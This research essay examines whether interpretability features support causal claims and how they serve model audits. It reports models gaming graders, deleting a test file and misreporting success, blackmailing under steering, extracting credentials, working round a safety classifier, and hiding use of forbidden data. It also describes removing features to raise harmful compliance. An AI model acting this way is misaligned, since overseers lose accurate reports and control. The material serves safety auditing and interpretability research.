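Even if a feature has an accurate label and recurs in every training run, a causal claim about it needs evidence from an intervention. Work on concept vectors showed how misleading a score can be without such evidence.

### How correlation misled concept vectors

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, describe a set of photographs in which cars and bicycles usually appear together. A classifier may recognise bicycles without using the cars at all, so that editing the cars out leaves its answer unchanged. Many explanation methods would still give "car" as a reason for the answer "bicycle". Goyal and colleagues propose measuring the causal concept effect instead:

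effect = average output after adding the concept − average output after removing it

with everything else in the image held fixed.

One experiment compared TCAV scores with the true effect of a concept, using generated images of a single coloured bar. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was colour. Recolouring each test bar gave the exact effect of colour on the network's output. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, so the true effect was zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

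A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose neuron 1 is 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal ones, neuron 2 is 1 for green and 0 for red, and the "vertical" output depends only on neuron 1. If 90% of green bars and 10% of red bars are vertical, the average activation is (0.9, 1) for green bars and (0.1, 0) for red ones. If an analyst uses the difference, (0.8, 1), as the vector for "green", a step along it raises neuron 1, and therefore the "vertical" output, on every image. The TCAV score is 1.0 although neuron 2 has no effect on that output. A linear classifier could avoid the mistake here, because neuron 2 separates the colours perfectly, but it would also give weight to neuron 1 if neuron 2 were noisy.

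Goyal and colleagues varied how strongly colour went with orientation:

| Horizontal bars that were red | Vertical bars that were red | True effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

TCAV doesn't measure the size of an effect, so the last two columns use different scales, and a score of 0.96 is not an overestimate of 0.39. But TCAV also gives a score of 0.76 to a concept with no effect, so its scores can't show whether the network uses a concept.

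Most concepts in real photographs are harder to edit than the colour of a bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a second network to generate pairs of images meant to differ only in the concept. One version estimated the concept's effect to within about 0.06 of the true value in every test on bars and composite photographs. However, the second network learns from the same correlated data, so it might add a car whenever it adds a bicycle.

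The same risk arises when an auditor picks the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that best separates test prompts from ordinary ones. If most of the test prompts ask for code, that feature may be one for code.

### Correcting a bottleneck's scores

In a concept bottleneck model, an experimenter can correct the concept scores and check whether accuracy rises. Parisini and colleagues call this response the only robust indicator of interpretability in a bottleneck, because it tests whether the final classifier f uses each score as the concept it is named after. They measure it with

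S = A_reference − A_corrected

where A_corrected is the model's accuracy after someone has corrected every concept, and A_reference is the accuracy of a classifier of the same kind trained on true concepts from the start. A score of zero means that f uses the true concepts as well as such a classifier can.

The test can distinguish models that look identical on ordinary measures. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on images of artificial 3D shapes, varying only λ, the weight on concept accuracy. Both models predicted every concept and every answer correctly, but S was zero at λ = 0.1 and 0.674 at λ = 0.01. Replacing the apparently perfect concept scores of the λ = 0.01 model with true values left its accuracy 67 percentage points below the reference.

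According to Parisini and colleagues, a model that responds poorly to concept corrections always has leakage, but a model that responds well may have it too. When models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, those with more leakage can even respond better.

In an extreme case, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary bird classifier, chose 22 of its neurons, and trained it to answer correctly whenever someone wrote the true values of 22 concepts into those neurons. The training didn't directly require the neurons to predict the concepts. The classifier still became responsive to corrections, and the neurons detected their concepts with an average AUC of about 0.81, compared with 0.94 in a standard independent bottleneck. A good response to corrections therefore shows that later layers can use a value someone writes in, but it is weaker evidence that the value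 they normally receive has the same meaning.

Someone testing an SAE feature has less information than someone testing a concept bottleneck, where the correct value for each concept and the correct final answer are known. Nobody knows how strongly a feature labelled "this is a test" should activate on a given prompt, or exactly how the output should change when an experimenter increases that activation.

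### Why a good detector can steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of detecting concepts in language models and steering the models towards them. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts per layer from a public list of SAE feature labels. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. The detection test included near misses, such as passages that use an ambiguous word in a different sense.

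In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero. For the methods that change activations, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

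| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
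| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples improved their detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made their steering slightly worse. A developer who checked only a feature's precision and recall would have learned almost nothing about its effect on the model.

Changing a feature may not change behaviour as its label predicts, partly because the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the direction in which the model represents it. Suppose that a concept has strength s, an unrelated property has strength n, and two neurons have the values (s + n, n). The model then represents the concept along (1, 0), but the direction that detects it perfectly is (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron from the first gives exactly s. Adding (1, −1) to the activation gives (s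 + n + 1, n − 1), which corresponds to a concept strength of s + 2 and an unrelated strength of n − 1. Steering with the detector therefore also weakens the unrelated property.

Adding (1, 0) would change only the concept. An experimenter can find that direction by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it, if the two properties are independent. In *AxBench*, this method detected concepts about as well as the probe and steered more than twice as well. This result fits the explanation, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

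An SAE can have separate directions for detecting a feature and for rebuilding the activation. Liu and Deng describe the first as reading from the model and the second as writing to it. A label based on activating passages describes only what the feature reads, so they predict a feature's effect from its writing direction, by calculating which output tokens it makes more likely. For about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models, these tokens formed a coherent group, such as "frozen", "chilled" and "refrigeration".

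To test these predictions, Liu and Deng removed 100 such features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the passage that activated it most. They measured how much the model's score changed for the token that the feature promoted most. As a control, they removed a feature of equal size that was active at the same position but did not promote a coherent group of tokens. Removing the tested feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, with a median change of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This is good evidence that some features affect the next token as predicted. An audit would need a similar test for behaviours such as refusal, which unfold over many tokens.

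Better labels also help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to the topic tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. For each site, they excluded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On Gemma-2-9B, the features from several sites reached the LoRA score from *AxBench* but scored below prompting. Results without the exclusion step were only modestly different, which supports Garriga-Alonso's view that automatic labelling causes much of the problem.

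The comparison with LoRA is rough because LoRA's score comes from the original *AxBench* concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because the model understood them better. The selected features also matched common topics unusually well. The experiment shows that some features steer as labelled and that a developer with suitable labelled data can find them, but it gives little indication of how a typical feature behaves.

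### How often a good label goes with a predictable effect

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured both properties across an entire dictionary in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP's image encoder, which supplies the visual input to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images.

Their interpretability score compares a feature's strength on many images with how well CLIP matches those images to each word in a list. The best-matching word becomes the label, and the closeness of the match is the score. To measure steerability, they set the feature to a high value and asked LLaVA to describe a blank white image in one word. The steerability score is the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's answer and the label. Raising the feature labelled "dishwasher" produced "dishwasher", but raising the one labelled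 "file cabinet" produced "fax".

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

About 81% of features were "low" (below the dictionary's average) on at least one measure, which Kulkarni and colleagues present as a serious weakness. But if two unrelated scores were each above average for half the features, 75% of features would be low on at least one, however good the dictionary was.

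Among features with high interpretability, 49% also had high steerability, compared with 41% of those with low interpretability. A clear label therefore made a predictable effect only slightly more likely. Bad labels may partly explain this weak relationship, since the steering test compares the output with whichever label CLIP assigned.

To repair the dictionary, Kulkarni and colleagues removed the features with the lowest combined scores, keeping 30,000. They then added a concept bottleneck for the concepts on a user's list that the remaining features did not cover. They trained it to reconstruct the activation, to identify the same concepts in an image as CLIP does, and to encode each concept in a form that the bottleneck can then detect.

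| Features | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Removed features | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Retained features | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| Added concepts | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Repaired dictionary | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Deleting features produced most of the improvement. The retained features alone score almost the same as the whole repaired dictionary, as expected, because the researchers selected them with the same kinds of score. The added concepts have the clearest labels but steer less well than the retained features, even though their training included a term for steering. Supplying human concepts in advance, as the older methods did, improved the labels more than the steering.

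### Features that look alike

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary study of features with similar descriptions but different effects. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE in which each feature reads from one layer and writes to several later ones. When asked for the colour of grass in one word, a model activated two features that both fired on text about green and favoured green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

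One feature had no effect because it was linked to later features for colour codes in programming, whereas the other was linked to features for naming colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to the code for blue. The first feature therefore did have a causal role, but only in a context that its description did not specify.

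To test whether such connections help predict effects, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, suppressing one feature changed the answer to a given prompt and suppressing the others did not. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely suppressing them was to change the answer. Anthropic then scored the position of the feature that did change it, from 0 for first to 1 for last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

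| Information about each feature | Average position of the effective feature |
|---|---|
| Activating passages | 0.457 |
| Activating passages and favoured tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating passages and later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The ranking based on activating passages alone, the usual basis for a feature label, was only slightly better than chance. Adding connections improved it, but the best result was still far from zero. Ten groups are too few to show how often look-alike features occur in practice.

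Another experiment tested features related to desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that someone plans to shut it down and finds evidence it could use to blackmail them. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses. Strengthening one desperation feature made it resort to blackmail, but strengthening the other candidates did not. The effective feature had links to later features for acting on desperation, while the others had links to features for discussing it.

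The candidates that had no effect are a rough control, since they show that not every push towards desperation leads to blackmail. But strengthening a feature shows only that it can produce a behaviour. To show that it did so in an earlier incident, an investigator would have to remove the feature from the original run and find that the behaviour disappears. For the same reason, showing that a model refused because it recognised a test requires an experiment that removes the recognition.

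### Separating a specific effect from general damage

A large enough change to the activations will alter almost any behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage". If removing a feature raises harmful compliance from 2% to 20%, but random changes of the same size raise it to 17%, only 3 of the 18 percentage points are specific to the feature. The sizes have to match because a weak intervention can look precise simply by doing little. The experimenter also needs to check unrelated abilities, since a model may stop refusing only because it can no longer reason.

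Luo, Liang and Xuan applied such controls to refusal in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026). They calculated a refusal direction by taking the average activation on prompts that the model refused and subtracting the average on harmful prompts that it answered. They then removed the SAE features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction, and compared this with steering along the refusal direction. A response counted as a success only if a judge model classified it as unsafe and an automatic check found the text coherent.

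In Gemma-2-9B, removing the SAE features at first seemed more efficient than steering along the refusal direction. For changes of equal total size, it produced 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful compliance. But the steering was spread over all the model's layers, so it was much weaker at any single layer than the SAE intervention, which was concentrated in one. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with both methods in the same layer. They also tested a version of the refusal direction built only from the directions of the selected SAE features.

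| Relative size of the change | SAE features removed | Harmful compliance: SAE features | Harmful compliance: refusal direction | Harmful compliance: direction rebuilt from the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 400 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.20 | 800 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.31 | 1,600 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

The advantage reversed at every size, and a second judge model gave the same result. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, removing SAE features kept a large lead, but it was compared only with steering spread over all layers. The lead might also shrink or reverse in a comparison within one layer. The researchers used the refusal direction to choose the features, so the experiment tests whether features allow finer control of a known target. It doesn't test features that an auditor finds by their labels.

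Removing 1,600 random features from Gemma-2-9B produced harmful compliance on only about 1.5% of prompts, so the selected features were more specifically connected to refusal than random ones. The random removal still cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70% to 38%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only about one point, so a developer who tested only knowledge would have missed the loss in mathematics.

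In Gemma-2-27B, removing 1,600 selected features changed the activations by 28% of their size, while removing 1,600 random features changed them by only 2%. A random control matched only on the number of features can therefore also be far too weak to show what a large disturbance does by itself.

Incoherent responses can also be misclassified as unsafe. When Luo and colleagues removed 3,200 features from Gemma-2-9B, only 31% of the responses were coherent. A person read 30 of the incoherent responses that the judge had classified as unsafe, and all 30 were degenerate text. The automatic check missed some of these problems. With 1,600 features removed from Gemma-2-2B, the apparent rate of harmful compliance was 47.7% under the first judge but 0.8% under a second judge, which assesses whether a response carries out the harmful request.

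No single feature controlled refusal in Gemma-2-9B. Removing the features most closely aligned with refusal one at a time raised harmful compliance to at most 4%, but removing hundreds together had a clear effect. An auditor who removes one "this is a test" feature and sees no change can't conclude that recognising the test had no influence on the model. Other features may carry the same information, and the network may partly compensate, as Nanda and colleagues warn. A stronger test would be to remove progressively larger groups of features and compare each removal with a random change of equal size.

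## What happened when audits used dictionary features

The refusal experiments started from a known behaviour, but auditors often don't know whether there is anything to find. Dictionary features help auditors only if they lead to true conclusions that chatting with the model or using a simpler tool would have missed.

### Audits with a known answer

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators to identify it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward-hacking objective, to score well in training instead of doing what its developers wanted, and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Auditors can therefore catch at least some concealed objectives, but four teams working on one model can't show how much any single tool contributed.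 The same teams also couldn't repeat the game, because they knew the answer afterwards.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start over as often as needed. The agent audited versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others are narrower, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treating everyone else normally. Another version hard-codes the test cases of impossible programming problems and presents the result as a complete solution.

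The researchers trained each of 14 behaviours into models in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, with one of two methods. The milder method trained a model to imitate answers with the confession removed, and the harsher one also used the original confessions as examples to avoid. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

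The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it could chat with the target and use at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

One tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Goodfire had published, with feature labels, for the original Llama model. Its raw output is too long for an agent to read, so the researchers filtered it. They ran the target on 50 generic prompts and kept the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model discarded features whose labels described grammar or other low-level properties. It then scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme, and the tool dropped every token that scored below 0.4.

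The filter depends on the labels being right. It also favors tokens whose features agree, so it may remove a token where one revealing feature fires alongside many unrelated ones. The agent could not see which features fired in a conversation it chose, because the tool always returned results for the same 50 prompts.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools needed no access to activations. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the target, and they raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. Five of the tools read or changed activations, and their average effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target:

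| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success rate from the five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Harsher | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Close to zero |
| Demonstrations | Harsher | −3.8 points |

An extra tool can lower the success rate because it takes up the agent's attention. Part of the decline came from one tool that steered targets towards honesty. The targets then often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

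SAEs did best on a target that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy until the bias emerged. Nanda and colleagues recommend using features this way, to suggest a hypothesis that something else then confirms. But the target was also one of the 12 on which the researchers had tuned their filter, so the result may overstate how much SAE features help. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two prompt-writing tools.

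A relevant feature, labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", was also active in the model that hard-codes test cases. The agent saw this and still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, so a missing or inactive feature can't explain the failure. It more closely resembles the result of the user study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which lists of concepts helped people guess a network's answer hardly more than example images did. Sheshadri and colleagues call the general pattern a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can surface good evidence without making the investigator more successful.

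For the target that flatters Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped. The most successful approach had the target write the user's messages instead of its own replies. The target wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another. The SAE probably failed because generic prompts rarely bring out a behaviour that depends on who is asking. Activation oracles used the same 50 prompts and didn't help either, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the problem is the probe dataset, as it was when the Pascal images gave different explanations from the ADE20k ones.

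*AuditBench* tests one way of presenting features to one fairly weak agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues write that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. The dictionary also predates the planted behaviours, so it may lack features for whatever the extra training added. But narrow training of this kind tends to leave traces in a model's activations that are unusually easy to read, so an objective that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find.

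### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the "fake content" feature

Developers publish system cards to report how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include interpretability tests. The model behaved very well in scenarios designed to elicit bad behaviour, but its outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use.

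The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a partly trained version of the model. They then looked for features that were more active in the final version than in an early one. On one set of tempting scenarios, the feature that increased most was labeled "fake or suspicious content". It also ranked first on scenarios about sabotaging research, third on financial crime and fifth on blackmail. For the first set, they measured the feature's activity only on the prompts, so the increase there could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about being tested.

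Defenders of dictionaries would expect this kind of discovery, since nobody had to name the concept beforehand. But human judgment still shaped the result. Nobody looked further into other features in the same top-ten lists, such as "colons after JSON field names in schemas" and "word fragments and partial tokens". An automatic pipeline labelled most of the features, but people wrote the labels for the four that the researchers singled out, and they already knew that the model often talked about tests.

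The steering experiments used six more features, with labels such as "fictional / hypothetical" and "living in a simulation or dream". None of the ten labels refers to testing an AI model. The dictionary may spread that concept over several features, as the work on days of the week would suggest, or the model may treat a test as another kind of fiction. An auditor who searched the labels for "this is a test" might have missed nearly all of these features.

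Without steering, the model mentioned a test on more than 80% of 100 tempting prompts and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the chosen features, or any of four directions derived from contrasting prompts, made it mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misbehaviour, at rates of up to 8–9%. As a control, suppressing ten random SAE features with changes of the same size had a smaller effect on mentions of tests and caused no misbehaviour, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The effect was a few percent on the sabotage scenarios and zero on financial crime.

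It is less clear what the suppression removed. Anthropic considers whether its directions combined awareness of tests with something about ethics, but finds this unlikely because the passages that activate the features don't suggest it. A similar mixture is harder to rule out for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which promotes output tokens including "fraud" and "suspicious". Several scenarios tempt the model to falsify records or delete evidence. Suppressing the feature might make the model less alert to fraud and so more likely to commit it, whether or not it thinks the scenario is a test. The effect would then come from information that the test-awareness interpretation leaves out, which would be the causal counterpart of leakage.

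One transcript counts somewhat against that alternative. With the feature suppressed, the model used data marked "do not use" and wrote that doing so violated policy, so it could evidently still recognise wrongdoing.

The researchers also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. For each of the 100 prompts, they sampled ten responses from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. A feature can therefore have a clear effect when researchers suppress it and still explain little of the model's ordinary behaviour.

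### Screening transcripts with features

In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 described SAE features as practical tools for investigating a model's behaviour, alongside activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. Two months later, the company used features on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use because of its hacking skills, describes a pipeline for screening transcripts from reinforcement learning:

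1. The researchers listed concepts such as reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of evaluation. An automated system wrote contrastive pairs of examples for these concepts, which the researchers used to pick matching SAE features. They added other features that had stood out in earlier investigations.
2. They periodically sampled transcripts and recorded the highest strength that each feature reached anywhere in a transcript. They flagged the transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
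3. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline removed clusters in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing a story about it.
4. Claude searched the remaining clusters for concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the worst.

The first step partly returns to the older approach. The directions come from the dictionary, but people again decide which concepts matter, and labelled examples determine which features represent them. A concern that nobody lists can enter the audit only if someone notices it during another investigation.

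A 99th-percentile threshold sounds strict, but it flags many ordinary transcripts if the list of features is long. Suppose that 50 features each exceed their threshold on 1% of ordinary transcripts, independently of one another. The share of transcripts that at least one feature flags is then

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about two in five. Long transcripts are also more likely to exceed a threshold, because they offer more chances for a high value. And if the model was already hunting for graders in many of the calibration transcripts, the cut-off for the relevant features would be high, and the same conduct in new transcripts would look normal.

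The third step deals with the features' inherent imprecision. A deception feature that fires on a story about a liar is working properly, but its label doesn't identify who is deceiving whom. An auditor has to read further to find out whether the model is describing deception or deceiving someone.

Anthropic ran these analyses on early versions of Mythos Preview and cautions that the final model may behave differently.

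### A search for grading files

In one transcript that the pipeline flagged, the model began searching the file system for anything related to scoring while working on a task. It eventually found files that specified the grading criteria. During the search, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" became active.

The feature gave the reviewers a good lead, and they could confirm the conduct from the search commands themselves. The case involved neither a false alarm nor a miss, but it doesn't show how common those are, because Anthropic chose it as one example out of many.

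The label also implies that the model treated its search as manipulation, which the commands don't establish. A feature that fires on any search for hidden information would have flagged the same transcript. To tell which kind of feature this is, a researcher could have a user openly ask the model to find the grading criteria, then see whether the feature still fires.

The label mattered more in another flagged transcript. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training environment left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature called "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as it considered doing this. Anthropic accepts that the solution was valid, but worries that training on it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally wrong. That worry is much weaker if the feature also fires on ordinary embarrassment about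 a clumsy workaround.

In a third case, the researchers could compare the features with the output of an activation verbaliser, an earlier version of the model that they had trained to describe single activations in words. A safety classifier had stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the flag later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although the text mentioned none of these. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Someone who had only the feature labels could easily have concluded that the model believed it was doing wrong.

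### Features that both promote and inhibit an act

The clearest mismatch between a feature's label and its effect came from an episode in which Mythos Preview had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials. When the user objected that it had managed this before, the model searched the system for access tokens, then tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" fired periodically and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

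Strongly amplifying the feature suppressed the search, often because the model refused the task as unsafe, whereas amplification should have increased searching if the feature drove it. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but because looking in memory never came up as an option and the model continued by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misconduct more frequent, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. All of these effects appeared at steering strengths well below those that garbled the model's output.

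Anthropic suggests that such features represent both an act and disapproval of it. A small increase brings the act to mind, while a large one triggers a refusal. Some invented numbers show how this could work:

| Change to the feature | Model considers the act | Refuses after considering it | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| No change | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| Moderately strengthened | 80% | 25% | 60% |
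| Greatly strengthened | 100% | 90% | 10% |

The last column is the share of cases in which the model considers the act and doesn't refuse. An experimenter who strengthened the feature only moderately would conclude that it promotes the act, while one who tried only large increases would conclude that it prevents the act. A TCAV score would miss this reversal because it measures only the effect of a very small step along the feature's direction.

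The direct evidence for this explanation is modest. The ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature are all negative and intense, including "disgusted" and "enraged", but the highest cosine similarity is only 0.13, which corresponds to less than 2% of the feature's squared length. The difference between refusing and never considering the act is better evidence because it shows that the two interventions work differently.

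The researchers also looked for directions that reliably affected destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. They tested SAE features whose interpretations seemed relevant, along with directions for emotions and personality traits. The three groups that reliably changed behaviour were positive emotions, negative emotions, and traits such as caution and perfectionism. The emotion and personality directions are derived from contrasting examples, as concept activation vectors are. *AxBench* had found a similar advantage for directions derived from average differences. But the names of the emotion and personality directions were no better than SAE feature labels at predicting their effects. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model spent less time deliberating.

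A result from Mythos Preview weakens an argument from the Sonnet 4.5 audit. The "fake or suspicious content" feature in Sonnet 4.5 had become more active during training, and suppressing it led to misbehaviour, so Anthropic inferred that its rise was probably part of why the model improved. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic struggled to find any clear correlation between a feature's causal effect and the change in its activity over training. The effects of individual features also often changed during training. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data gave a better explanation by turning up examples that rewarded very similar conduct.

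### The deleted test file

In the third main case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so the model deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that all five target tests passed and did not mention the deletion.

The model never mentioned a grader, but the verbaliser's descriptions referred to one on about 10% of the transcript's tokens and included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". An SAE feature for self-aware rule-breaking fired during the deletion, and other features suggested that the model represented its action as harmful or illegal, but none indicated that it was thinking about a grader.

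Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbaliser because its descriptions were persistent, and attributes the gap to limitations of its SAEs, which may be too small to have learned the feature. If so, this is a real example of an incomplete dictionary, the same fault that annotators' concept lists had. But a narrower feature may instead have absorbed the concept, several features may each carry part of it, or the right feature may have fired under a label that nobody recognised. A larger dictionary would help if the SAEs were too small, but it might make absorption worse.

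The verbaliser could also be wrong. According to the task's instructions, most of the reward depended on fixing the failing tests, so the activations were bound to contain information about grading. The verbaliser may have picked this up and added a worry that the activations did not contain. Researchers could check by running it on transcripts with the same instructions in which the model deleted nothing. They could also train a linear probe for thoughts about graders and see whether it responds at the same tokens. Anthropic did not test whether any awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

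In the same audit, Anthropic draws a conclusion from the absence of feature activity. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It used the answer without disclosing this and widened its confidence interval to make the result look less suspicious. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared, but no concerning feature had been active when the model wrote the search. Anthropic takes the absence of such features at that point as a sign that the search was accidental.

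That inference is more reasonable than it would be for thoughts about a grader. The dictionary did contain a snooping feature, which had fired in a different episode, and the debugging offers an innocent explanation. But the inference depends on the snooping feature responding to this kind of snooping, and the deleted test file is a reason to check this before relying on it.

### Tools that describe activations in words

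To detect when the model was aware of being tested, the Mythos Preview audit relied less on SAE features than the Sonnet 4.5 audit had. The researchers measured awareness that the model didn't mention with the verbaliser and a probe made from contrasting prompts. They found some sign of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, most of it unspoken, and in about 0.3% of turns in real coding work inside the company. For the steering experiments, they used three directions from contrasting prompts and no SAE features. The probe was noisy, and Anthropic found that its results correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's.

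Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) described a similar screening pipeline that used trained probes instead of SAE features. The probes screened every transcript during most of the later training, whereas the earlier pipeline had screened only a sample. A Claude-based investigator then examined the concerning transcripts, mainly with a natural language autoencoder, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool for describing activations in words.

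A probe's name can mislead, just as a feature's can. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model had found a finished solution in a project's history and copied from it without telling the user. The flag was useful, but the copying had no obvious connection to boredom. Anthropic also warns that the autoencoder's descriptions can be hallucinated. On their own, they show at most that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

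By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 based its analysis of model internals on a natural language autoencoder and did not mention SAE features there. The investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so the autoencoder helped to interpret suspicious behaviour more than to discover it. The activations again came from an early version of the model. The shift to such tools fits the priorities Lindsey announced in December.

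Some of these descriptions are easier to check than others. In one conversation, Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and told the user that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs. One of the autoencoder's descriptions said that the model "never actually ran it in the session". This was certainly true, because the model couldn't run code in that conversation. In another conversation, the model supported a lonely and dependent user over many simulated months, and handled it well. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Much later, the model briefly wondered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play or a consistency test. That gives the descriptions some support, but it doesn't establish what the model represented in the earlier months.

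## Which safety-case claims the features can support

In the audits so far, auditors mostly used features to decide what to investigate, then read the transcript or ran another test before drawing a conclusion. In a safety case, the feature becomes part of the argument, so readers need to know how likely it is to mislead them. That depends on whether the developer claims presence, absence or causation.

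### What weakens each kind of claim

False firing is the most serious problem for a presence claim. A test feature that responds to stock phrases, or whose label comes from unrepresentative text, may be active when the model has recognised nothing. Information hidden in how strongly the feature fires matters only if the developer relies on that strength. Gaps in the dictionary don't weaken the claim, because a missing feature can't make another one fire. It also matters little whether a second training run would produce the same feature, as long as this one passes its own tests.

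Claims that a model represents a concept are the easiest to support, but they are narrow. A developer needs evidence from outside the dictionary to argue that the model was deceiving its user and not just representing deception.

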